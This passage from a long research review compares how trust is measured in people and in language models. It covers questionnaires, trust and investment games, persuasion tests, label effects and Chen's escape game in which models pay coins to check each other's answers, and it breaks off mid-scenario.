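| Two questionnaire components | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Two investment budgets | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion tests | 0.88 |
| Questionnaire and investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
| Questionnaire and persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment and persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

Measures of the same type agree at least moderately, but 20 of the 21 correlations between measures of different types are negative. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking a model about its trust can't reliably show how it will behave, and that a check based only on questionnaires or trust games could miss the models' openness to persuasion.

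The absence of a positive relation is enough to support this conclusion. The evidence for a negative relation is weaker. With 24 set-ups, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 21 correlations do, and about one would be expected to by chance. Both involve investments of $1,000, and neither involves persuasion. The agreement within types is also uneven, since the correlation between the smallest and largest budgets is 0.18, which is not significantly different from zero.

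The most negative correlation, between faith and investments of $1,000, comes mostly from differences between the methods. Small talk raised faith and slightly lowered these investments, while system prompts alone raised the investments and did little for faith. The ordinary correlation for this pair is −0.53, close to the rank correlation. It shrinks to about −0.10 after subtracting each method's average, which leaves only differences between versions of the same method. So if a friendlier chat raises stated faith more than another chat, we can infer almost nothing about investment.

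The measures also differ in precision. A score for faith in one set-up is based on 18 answers, six from each model, while a score for the politicians is based on 3,675. Random variation in the measures with fewer answers would hide some real agreement, but it would not turn a strong positive relation into a negative one.

### The same dispute about people

Economists had a similar argument about people long before. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, 196 of whom played a version of the trust game three to four weeks later. After the players met their partners, the sender could pass on up to $15, which the experimenter doubled. None of ten broad measures of trusting attitudes, such as agreement that most people can be trusted, correlated significantly with trusting choices.

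An index of past behaviour, such as how often students lent money to friends or left their door unlocked, was a better predictor of the amount sent, with a correlation of 0.22. Two more precise questions about trusting strangers also predicted behaviour. The broad attitude questions instead predicted how much students returned when they were the receivers, with a correlation of 0.34, so people who say that others can be trusted may be describing their own trustworthiness.

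Even two behavioural measures of trust were only weakly correlated. Glaeser and colleagues also asked the students how much they would value an envelope addressed to them and containing $10 if an experimenter dropped it somewhere for a stranger to find. A high value suggests trust that the stranger will send it on. The correlation between this value and the amount sent in the trust game was 0.16, which was marginally significant.

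Later research has not settled the matter. In *Measuring trust*, Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) repeated the original procedure and got the same result. But according to *Understanding Trust*, a 2003 study of German households by Fehr and colleagues found the reverse, with similar attitude questions predicting how much people sent and not how much they returned. *Understanding Trust* tries to explain the contradiction by dividing trust into senders' beliefs about the receiver and their own preferences, such as how they feel about risk or about giving money away. On this account, a survey question and a game can give different results because they capture these components in different proportions.

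That explanation could apply to language models too, since some of the investment prompts reward generosity. But the human and AI results are less alike than they look, because the two studies made different comparisons. Glaeser and colleagues correlated scores across people to test whether students who reported more trust also sent more money. Buyl and colleagues averaged scores over the three models, then correlated them across set-ups to test whether methods that raise one measure also raise another. A treatment could raise stated trust and investment equally in everyone, even if people who reported more trust did not invest more than others.

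The questions also differed: Glaeser and colleagues' attitude questions were about people in general, while Rempel's scale is about one partner. In a fair human comparison, pairs of people would chat, fill out a trust scale about each other, play the investment game and try to persuade each other.

### Persuasion without trust

A trustor may change its answer because it trusts its partner, because it finds the argument convincing, or out of politeness. Since the arguments are identical across set-ups, how convincing they are can't explain differences between set-ups, but politeness could. Buyl and colleagues suggest that a tendency to please others affects the questionnaire answers, and some of their results suggest that it affects persuasion at least as much.

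One system prompt, which doesn't mention trust, describes the trustor as learning from a more experienced model, with humility and a strong desire to grow. Used alone, it raised persuasion more than any other system prompt, by 20.0 points on the contested questions and 17.1 on the politicians. But the trustor didn't describe its partner as any more trustworthy. Dependability fell by 8.3 points, and faith and predictability hardly changed.

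Other system prompts come close to instructing the trustor to be persuaded. One describes it as "open to persuasion", and two others describe it as welcoming disagreement or challenges. A model that then changes its answer is partly following instructions. The small talk contains no such instructions, so its effect on persuasion is better evidence.

The six prewritten dialogues show most clearly how the measures diverge. If persuasion measured trust, the scripts in which the parties have a history should have raised it more. The opposite happened:

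| Average change (points) | Parties with a history | Parties getting to know each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | +4.2 | −2.5 |
| Faith | +12.0 | +5.6 |
| Predictability | +7.4 | +1.2 |
| Contested questions | +10.1 | +15.8 |
| Politicians | +1.6 | +6.4 |

Here questionnaire scores changed with the relationship in the text, as a trust measure should, but persuasion did not. The trustor's own lines may explain this. In two of the scripts between new acquaintances, the trustor says it values a balanced view, and a model that has apparently just written this may be more willing to reconsider. This is a guess, since there were only three scripts of each kind.

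The control condition also had no earlier conversation, rather than a neutral one, so some of the effect of small talk may come from any friendly exchange, or even from any text before the argument. A better test would have a third party deliver the argument after the chat. If the trustor changed its answer just as often for this stranger, the chat would have made it more agreeable in general rather than more trusting of its partner.

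### Who the partner is

Buyl and colleagues call the relationship dyadic, but in 11 of the 24 set-ups the trustor had only a script or a system prompt and exchanged nothing with a second model before the measurement. According to the preprint's appendix, the trustee in the scripts "never actually needs to see" the conversation. Where a second copy made small talk, it played a part the researchers had given it. The two models could respond to each other during this chat, but afterwards the second copy could not react to an investment or a changed answer.

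It is also doubtful whether the trustor treated its partner as an AI. Chat models receive messages labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, and the user is normally a person. Buyl and colleagues labelled the trustee's messages as the user's. Unless a system prompt included the information, nobody told the trustor that its partner was another language model, although a few conversations might have revealed this. The podcast partner with a new microphone and the client with anxiety also sound human.

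If the trustor assumed its partner was an ordinary user, the small-talk and script conditions measured an AI's trust in a person as much as its trust in another AI. Developers train chat models to be helpful to users, which could explain both the friendly questionnaire answers and the changed opinions.

The fifth system prompt, which said only that the partner was another language model, bears on this directly. In the preprint, it led to a numbered key finding that models need to know about a specific relationship in order to trust each other, and that knowing they are talking to an AI is not enough. The published version keeps the claim but no longer numbers it among the key findings. It describes the performance of this prompt as "generally" rather than "clearly" worse than that of the others, and adds that models might still favour their own kind, as people sometimes favour members of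 their group. (Its introduction still announces five key findings, but lists four.)

Whether the claim is right depends on the measure. The fifth prompt alone raised persuasion by only about one point on each test, while the other four raised it by an average of 14.6 points on the contested questions and 10.4 on the politicians. For investments, the pattern is different:

| Investment budget | "Another language model" only | Average of the four relationship prompts |
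|---|---|---|
| $10 | +12.5 | +10.8 |
| $1,000 | +11.7 | +9.6 |
| $100,000 | +3.6 | +8.9 |

With the two smaller budgets, naming the partner as an AI raised investments at least as much as describing a relationship did. This is weak evidence of trust in AI partners, because a 12.5-point change corresponds to fewer than five of 36 answers switching from nothing to the whole budget. But the result contradicts the general claim that trust didn't increase.

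Two of the small-talk set-ups allow a cleaner comparison. In both, the trustee had no advice on building rapport. The only difference was that the trustor had no system prompt in the first, while in the second its system prompt said it was talking to another language model. On the contested questions, persuasion rose by 17.4 points in the first and 16.9 in the second. On the politicians, it rose by 7.9 and 8.5 points. After a friendly chat, telling the trustor that its partner was a language model therefore made almost no difference to persuasion. None of the system prompts said that the partner was a person, so the experiment can't show whether these models trust an AI more or less than they would trust a human.

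## Games and judgements with human and AI partners

To find out whether a trustor treats people and AI systems differently, a researcher has to change what the trustor believes about its partner and keep everything else the same. Several experiments do this with human trustors, and a few with language models. But in many games said to show how language models trust, the model is told only that its partner is "another player", so these games don't test trust between AIs. The trustor's belief doesn't have to be true, so an experimenter can give the same partner different labels and separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

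### People who think they are playing against an AI

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people aged 18 to 29 play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Participants played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, presented as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, and earned cash in proportion to their points. All three opponents were really GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

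The participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the language model. The human label therefore added about three cooperative rounds in 50. Both differences from the human condition are statistically significant (p = 0.03), but a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would raise both p-values above 0.05.

Most of the difference came from the 15 men, who cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed human and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. Calculated from the overall averages, the women's rates were about 50% with the supposed human, 53% with the rule-based program and 44% with the language model. The paper gives 42.4% for the women with the language model, which is the same as the men's figure for the rule-based program and looks like a copying error. For the women, the kind of machine seems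 to have mattered more than whether the opponent was human, though groups of 15 are too small to be sure.

Less cooperation doesn't necessarily mean less trust. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Someone might defect against a machine because they fear it will defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and don't mind taking advantage of it. The second motive would fit Buyl and colleagues' view that nobody expects altruism towards a tool.

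The participants did reciprocate, however. When Jiang and colleagues asked which of the two AI opponents they had punished or rewarded more often, 87% chose the language model. The question forced a choice, so it doesn't show how often they punished or rewarded their opponents. But it suggests that people are more willing to reciprocate when they see an AI as an opponent that makes its own decisions. 60% found the supposed rule-based program more reliable, although the two opponents were the same model.

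A trust game with a human sender and an AI receiver would better separate the fear of being exploited from the desire to exploit, because the sender can't gain by exploiting the receiver. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that these roles also match most collaboration between people and language models. The person delegates a task, and the model's work determines whether the person benefits from trusting it.

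When people don't know that a partner is an AI, they may trust it more than a person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on romance scams in which 22 people interacted for seven days with two partners, a human operator and a language model, who both followed the same instructions for winning trust. The participants reported significantly more trust in the language model (p = 0.007). When they were then told that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 correctly picked it out, so they had noticed something different about it without becoming suspicious. Together with the prisoner's dilemma results, this suggests that an AI label can lower cooperation while the way a language model converses raises trust.

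The pairing can also affect how well partners understand each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired people with people, people with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with another copy of itself. For 50 rounds, the partners took turns describing abstract figures for the other to identify, and the people did not know what kind of partner they had. According to the paper's full title, people and language models both learned to form conventions, "just not with each other". Two copies of one model have an obvious advantage in guessing what the other means. The result is also about coordination rather than trust, but a trustor that misunderstands its partner may mistake a failure of communication for a failure of trustworthiness.

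### Labels on identical text

Researchers can test the effect of a label more cleanly on a text, because a text doesn't react to its reader. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters couldn't tell human from AI text when it was unlabelled, but they preferred text marked "Human Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

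It is tempting to call this a penalty for AI, but it may be a bonus for humans. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) includes a group of readers who saw online-style comments without any label. Among participants who correctly remembered their label, average trust was:

| Label | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 |
| Human + AI | 3.34 |
| AI + Human | 2.98 |
| AI | 2.88 |
| No label | 2.71 |

The human label raised trust by about one point over no label, while the AI label made no significant difference. This may be because people now suspect unlabelled text of being AI-written, so the AI label gives them no new information. According to the paper's full title, such cues also bias people's judgements of fallacies more than they bias those of language models.

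Not every study finds a preference for human authors. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), participants rated human and ChatGPT texts as about equally competent and trustworthy, even when they knew the source, and found the ChatGPT texts clearer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that labeling a text as AI-generated often makes it less persuasive, though the size of the effect varies. In one experiment, people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

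Another experiment in the survey found that people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but were just as likely to intend to use or share the advice. The woman with the rash might likewise say that she trusts doctors more than chatbots and still cancel her appointment.

### Language models judging people

When a language model is the trustor and a person is the trustee, a researcher can describe the person however the experiment requires. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 1,000 people. Each prompt described someone with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave the person's age, gender and religion.

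The model first commented on the person's prospects or on the user's plan. It then expressed its trust as a number, such as how much to lend a friend or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. Finally, it filled out a questionnaire about the person's three qualities. Each of the five scenarios had 144 descriptions, and Lerman and Dover ran each description 12 times on each model, for a total of 43,200 runs.

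Models and people both noticed the differences in quality, but the models reacted more strongly. In a scenario about a company's senior manager, the high-competence description raised competence ratings by an average of 3.58 points among the models and 1.57 among the people. The models also kept the three qualities further apart. The table shows correlations between the ratings in this scenario:

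| Qualities compared | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and benevolence | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Competence and integrity | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The descriptions varied the three qualities independently, so the correlations in people's judgements show a halo effect. People who read that a manager was kind also tended to think the manager was honest. The models' judgements were closer to the theory of Mayer and colleagues, which treats the qualities as separate. The models may have learned this separation from the research literature, and Lerman and Dover included scenarios outside the workplace partly for that reason.

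The models' decisions also followed the descriptions more closely than people's did. In the loan scenario, the correlation between the competence rating and the size of the loan was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for people. The three qualities explained almost none of the variation in people's donations to a nonprofit organisation.

Some of this consistency comes from the design. The 1,728 runs of GPT-5 in each scenario are repeated answers from one model, while the 200 people each have their own idea of what a reasonable donation is. One person who made hundreds of these decisions might look much more consistent than the group. The models also rated the person's qualities in the same conversation, after making their decision, which could have made the ratings and decisions agree more. Lerman and Dover acknowledge both problems.

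Consistent judgements can still be unfair. In the loan scenario, most of the models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman with the same qualities. They also recommended between $2,000 and $14,000 more for Jewish applicants, depending on the model. The people showed weaker and less regular biases of this kind.

The prompts ask for advice, so the model has nothing at risk. If the babysitter is careless, the user's child suffers. The experiment therefore measures how far a model recommends that the user trust another person.

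### Games against "another player"

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play Berg and colleagues' trust game. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 of its $10, compared with $6.00 for people in an earlier study. But in the standard prompt, the researchers told the model only that it had been paired online with another player, whose identity it didn't know.

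It is also unclear who the trustor was. Each model played one of 53 invented characters, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in New York, and several of the published prompts tell it to forget that it is an AI and act as a human being. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to test whether language models can stand in for people in social research. But the results show how a model imitates a person dealing with a stranger, so they are weak evidence about trust between AIs.

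Much of what GPT-4 sent was probably generosity. It still sent $6.30 when the other player couldn't return anything, only $0.60 less than when they could. For people, the average fell by $2.40, from $6.00 to $3.60. Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4 as anticipating reciprocity in a human-like way. Its change was in the same direction as people's, but a quarter of the size.

GPT-4 also took risks on a person more readily than on a gamble. It could keep $5 or accept a 46% chance of $10, and it accepted in 72% of cases when the outcome depended on another player and 21% when it depended on luck. The figures for people were 54% and 29%. Here too, generosity could explain part of the gap, because keeping the $5 left the other player with nothing, while the gamble affected nobody else's money.

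Two studies of repeated games reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, but they had different standards for what counts as human-like. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 behaved much like people when two copies played each other for several rounds. Ou and colleagues found that language models and people differed most in repeated play.

Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns they had noticed in human games. The receiver usually returns more than the sender sent, the returned share stays fairly stable, and the amounts don't fluctuate sharply. Each pattern appeared in at least 14 of GPT-4's 16 games. However, a program that always sent $5 and another that always returned $7 would also produce all three patterns without responding to each other.

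Ou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play both sides of a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024, without giving them invented biographies. They compared the results with those of 82 women from an earlier experiment. In a single game, the chatbots and the women all sent about half of their points. The chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of what they could have returned, compared with 17% for the women.

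In six-round games, the women returned 34% in the first round, twice as much as in a single game, and they rewarded good partners. When a receiver returned a share 10 percentage points larger, women who were senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. The chatbots hardly reciprocated as senders. The same increase raised ChatGPT-4's next transfer by 0.3 points and lowered Bard's by 0.5 and Claude's by 2.3.

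Each chatbot played against itself, so it had no separate partner to learn about. The models are also several generations old. Still, the results show that a model can send a human-like amount in the first round without following a human-like strategy in the rest of the game.

### Models that know what their partner is

Xie and colleagues also ran versions in which they told the models whether the other player was a human or a language model. Most models sent more to a human. Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less than usual to a language model. But the two prompts differed in other ways. One described the partner as "a complicated LLM", while the other only added that the partner was a real person. If the models were still playing human characters, they may also have reproduced how people in their training data write about dealing with machines.

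A preference for humans can also depend on how the experimenter measures it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in mid-2024 in two ways. First they asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model gave the human expert a higher average rating, by between 5 and 31 points.

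The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a good judge would have chosen it half the time. The models chose it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance or criminal reoffending. When the task was to predict heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the human in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

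The wording could explain part of the contradiction. The rating question compared a human expert with a plain algorithm, and when Bo and colleagues called it an "expert algorithm" instead, the models rated it higher. The models also saw a track record when betting but not when rating. But that doesn't explain why models bet on algorithms with the worse record. People tend to make the opposite mistake and avoid an algorithm after seeing it err.

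The ratings were lower still when the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent". This was the experiment's closest test of trust between language models, and there was no sign that they favour other language models. The bets were on algorithms in general, so they don't show whether a model would also bet on another language model with a poor record.

### Partner, trustor or history

The trustor's own instructions can have a much larger effect than the partner's label. In the ten-round game by Li and colleagues, a program returned a fixed share of whatever the model sent. The researchers told each model to maximise profit, be helpful or seek risk. The table shows earnings as a share of the most a sender could have earned with perfect knowledge of the program.

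| Model and instruction | Program returns 0% | Program returns 50% | Program returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, be helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A sender who never sends anything finishes with $100, which is all of the possible earnings when the program returns nothing, two-thirds when it returns 50%, and one-third when it returns everything. The profit-maximising o3-mini earned close to these shares, so it can hardly have trusted the program at all. When a few words in the prompt made it risk-seeking instead, the same model trusted unconditionally, sending everything in every round even when the program returned nothing.

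When told to maximise profit, o1-mini behaved like o3-mini. In one transcript, it reasoned that a selfish receiver would keep everything, as if the game had only one round. DeepSeek-R1 instead considered sending a small amount first to test the receiver. Both models faced the same programs under the same instruction, so this is another difference between trustors. It also shows that some newer models can learn from repeated play, unlike the chatbots Ou and colleagues tested.

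Ou and colleagues likewise found that personas mattered more than anything else they varied. Telling a chatbot to act as a selfish or an unselfish player changed its transfers and returns 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching to another company's chatbot did. In a single game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% of its points as a selfish player and 73% as an unselfish one, and Claude sent 20% and 87%. The women differed less. Those who had been selfish in a separate giving task sent about 49%, and those who had been unselfish sent about 66%.

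In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied the trustor, the partner and the partner's history in a single game. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on thousands of invented documents about people who use AI assistants. The documents for the "prosocial" copies described most users as trying to help others, while those for the "antisocial" copies described most users as exploiting others. The copies then played the sender in the trust game from Xie and colleagues.

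In some versions, the prompt included a record of the partner's last ten exchanges with other players. The partner was a person or, more specifically, a person who used AI assistants. In another version, a random device determined how much money came back. On average, the copies sent the following amounts out of $10:

| Partner and record | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
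| AI-assistant user, generous record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.20 |

When the partner was human, the partner's record mattered most. A bad record cost the partner $4.30 with the prosocial copies and about $7.20 with the antisocial copies. Describing the partner as a user of an AI assistant made no difference to what the prosocial copies sent but halved what the antisocial copies sent. A label can therefore have a large effect on one trustor and none on another, depending on what they learned to expect in training.

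The antisocial copies were wary of people rather than of risk in general. They sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of their money to a device with the same record. Sending money to the device is defensible if a random device's past results do little to predict its next one. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the prosocial copies sent more to the device than the antisocial copies did, so only part of this pattern holds across models.

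Some results are hard to explain as trust of any kind. After a record of three exploitative exchanges, both sets of Qwen copies sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial copies sent $4.30. More evidence of bad behaviour should not make a partner look better. The antisocial copies expected about $15 back if they sent all $10 to an AI-assistant user with a generous record, almost the same as the prosocial copies expected, but they sent only $3.70. Their stated expectations did not predict their behaviour, much as questionnaire answers did not predict investments in the experiment by Buyl and colleagues.

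Kumar and colleagues also tested partners described as AI agents, with no record. The prosocial copies expected more back from these partners than the antisocial copies did, but the two groups differed less in how much they sent than they did with human partners. That makes sense, since the training documents were about human users. A developer could therefore make a model suspicious of people without making it equally suspicious of other AI agents.

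For language models, the instructions given to the trustor have the largest effect, because they can change a transfer from nothing to the whole budget. The partner's history can matter nearly as much if the model has it in its context and its instructions allow it to respond. Whether the partner is a human or an AI has a smaller and less predictable effect. Repetition alone had little effect on the older chatbots, but it doubled what the women in the comparison group returned.

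The label also had a modest effect on people in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can set a person's attitude to risk with one line of text. The comparison is rough, because the people and the models played different games and only the people played for real money. Still, a manufacturer that wants to predict how its purchasing agent will treat an AI seller should probably check the agent's system prompt first, and then which of the seller's past deliveries the agent can see.

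## Experiments on checking, relying on and remembering a partner

A record of past deliveries is useful to a purchasing agent only if it changes what the agent does, such as how often it checks the supplier's stock before accepting a promise. Three experiments from 2026 tested how language models act on what they learn about a partner. Researchers have also run many experiments on people who receive AI advice, which are a useful comparison because only the person has to decide whether to trust the other.

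### When people check an AI's advice

People accept a lot of wrong advice from AI, although incentives and feedback can make them more careful. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people had help from an AI that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half worked for a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others.

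In the checking formula, the bonus raised the cost of an uncaught error, and the feedback gave people evidence about the AI's reliability. The same people received both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Money alone may do little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Valerio Capraro and colleagues let some participants ask an AI for help and gave others no AI. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to wrong AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. One of the experiments also varied whether participants had money at stake:

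| Effect of access to the AI (points) | Nothing at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "I don't know" | −15.9 | −19.3 |
| Accuracy | −17.6 | −16.1 |
| Confidence | +46.4 | +35.9 |

Only the difference in confidence is statistically significant. The AI made participants less overconfident when money was at stake than when it wasn't, but it harmed their accuracy about as much in both cases. Perhaps people need evidence that an AI makes mistakes before a bonus makes them cautious, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

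Whether someone checks an AI's answers at all may depend more on the person than on the question, although 38.9% of respondents in a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot and could also open other sources. Of these participants, 82 opened sources unrelated to the AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. This looks like what Kenny calls an actor effect, here a tendency to check any partner's answers, but it could also be an attitude to chatbots in particular, since all the partners were chatbots.

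Stated trust is a weak guide to such behaviour. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they followed an AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at resisting its mistakes. The article reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two abilities, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The higher figures seem to be correlations mislabelled as explained variation.

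Participants in these experiments had no social reason to accept the AI's advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which examines incentives for people who use AI advice, describes the advice as coming "without reciprocal obligations". Buyl and colleagues give a similar reason for treating human trust in AI as a separate case.

### An escape game in which checking costs money

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between language models by how often they paid to check each other's work. The models played a game with the following rules:

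- Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape. Each knows one part, which is the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle.
- Each agent starts with four coins. In every round, it can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password.
- A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.
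- Agents that escape score the coins they have left. The others score nothing.

An agent can put a teammate's answer into the password without having seen it, but it risks its life if it doesn't check the answer. Agents A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a program, and a script determines in which games it answers wrongly. The other agents can only infer that D has failed, either when their own solution to D's puzzle conflicts with D's or when a teammate dies after volunteering a password.

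Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so a raw count of checks isn't a good measure of trust. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which gets the same prompt and can reason normally within a game but starts every game without the usual summary of earlier ones. If the model checks less when it has the summary, Chen counts the difference as trust.

The table shows the average number of checks per game by the three copies together. The last column covers only the games after D's failure.

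| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. The two smaller models cut it less. Chen reports the decrease for GPT-5.4 mini as statistically significant in the main text but as not significant in the appendix.

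### How the models responded to failures

A single failure in the first game affected the models very differently. GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more than they did with a flawless D, but less than their memoryless versions did. Gemini Pro checked about as much as its memoryless version. Chen concludes that an early failure prevents part of the usual reduction in checking, but Sonnet checked the same amount in total with and without the failure.

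The models also differed in whom they checked. After the failure, GPT-5.1 made 48% of its checks on D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet made about a quarter of their checks on D with or without memory. Chen interprets this as suspicion of the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

D could also lose trust it had earned. When D failed twice after three reliable games, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

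Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. When D was flawless, most of the drop in checking came within a few games. After a failure, checking fell gradually, and with most models it was still above the level for a flawless D at the end of the eleven games. Chen compares this with research on people, in which bad impressions outweigh good ones.

The models aimed a larger share of their later checks at D after two failures in a row than after two separate ones. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A trustor that only counted failures would have treated the two records alike, and one that gave more weight to recent events would have been warier after the failure in game 5. Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easier to summarize as evidence that D is unreliable.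 The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the timing of the failures affected whom these models checked rather than how much.

A good early record did not always reduce later checks on D. Late in the series, Opus aimed fewer checks at D if the two consecutive failures had come after three good games than if they had come at the start (39% against 55%). GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro aimed more checks at D when the failures came after the good games (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini Pro). The differences between models are tentative because each result comes from only ten runs per model.

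In this game, models that checked less generally did better. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every pattern of failures, and Gemini Flash had the lowest. Nearly all deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody had volunteered a password. But the game penalizes delay, and its puzzles are simple arithmetic. More checking might serve a purchasing agent well if it can wait a day before placing a large order.

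### What the memoryless baseline measures

The fall in checking is weaker evidence of trust in D than it seems. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made 2.80 checks per game, and only 7% of them, or about 0.2, were on D. Even stopping those entirely would explain less than a tenth of its reduction of 2.38 checks, most of which came from checking its own copies less. For Opus, checks on D account for very roughly 1.0 of the reduction of 3.5.

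A model that remembers earlier games can also learn that the puzzles are easy and that the team usually escapes. Chen argues that a model that only learned to save coins would check less regardless of D's record. The effects of D's failures suggest that most of the models were responding to D's behavior. But the baseline removes all memory of the game, so comparing against it can't separate trust in a partner from experience with the task.

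No experiment can provide the same baseline for a person, because a person is new to the game only once, while Chen could run at least 50 memoryless games with each model. Researchers who study people have to use other comparisons. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists rated their trust in a pill-recognition system after each of 100 trials, and the researchers subtracted the previous rating from each new one. The differences show how trust changed from one trial to the next, but every rating also reflects all the earlier trials.

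People also change for reasons unrelated to their partner. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) had participants complete 160 rounds with an AI assistant that predicted whether someone was over 21, then asked the participants when they had begun to feel tired. A person who checks less in round 150 may trust the assistant more or may want to finish. A language model can start its fiftieth game unaffected by the previous 49.

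Researchers can still estimate the average effect of experience by randomly assigning some people to play with a history and others without one. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* used a similar design for a different question. Its first study assigned 189 people to advisers presented as algorithms or human experts, and found higher initial trust in the algorithms (4.79 against 4.44). Such comparisons give average differences between groups, so they can't show how much a particular person would have checked without a memory of the partner.

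A different baseline, which would work for both people and models, is to let trustors remember all the earlier games but give them a new partner in each one. They would know the game as well as trustors who kept the same partner, so if those with the same partner checked even less, that would be better evidence of trust in that partner.

D follows a script, which limits what the game can show about trust between AIs. D gives the same answers whether its teammates check all of them or none, so in the formal models' terms it is a tool of unknown reliability. It has no trust in its teammates to measure, and Chen acknowledges that an interactive partner could produce different results. A person could also read out D's answers from the same script, and the models playing with D would have no reason to behave differently unless somebody told them.

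### Knowing when a check is worthwhile

Chen's measure shows when a model checks less, but not whether it should check less. Chu and Huang could answer that question because they had calculated the best decision at every stage of their 324 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent must complete three jobs, the first and last in field X and the second in field Y. For each job, it can delegate to a partner or pay for a backup that is certain to succeed.

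The partner is good at X with a probability of 70%. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the correct calculation for the last job runs as follows:

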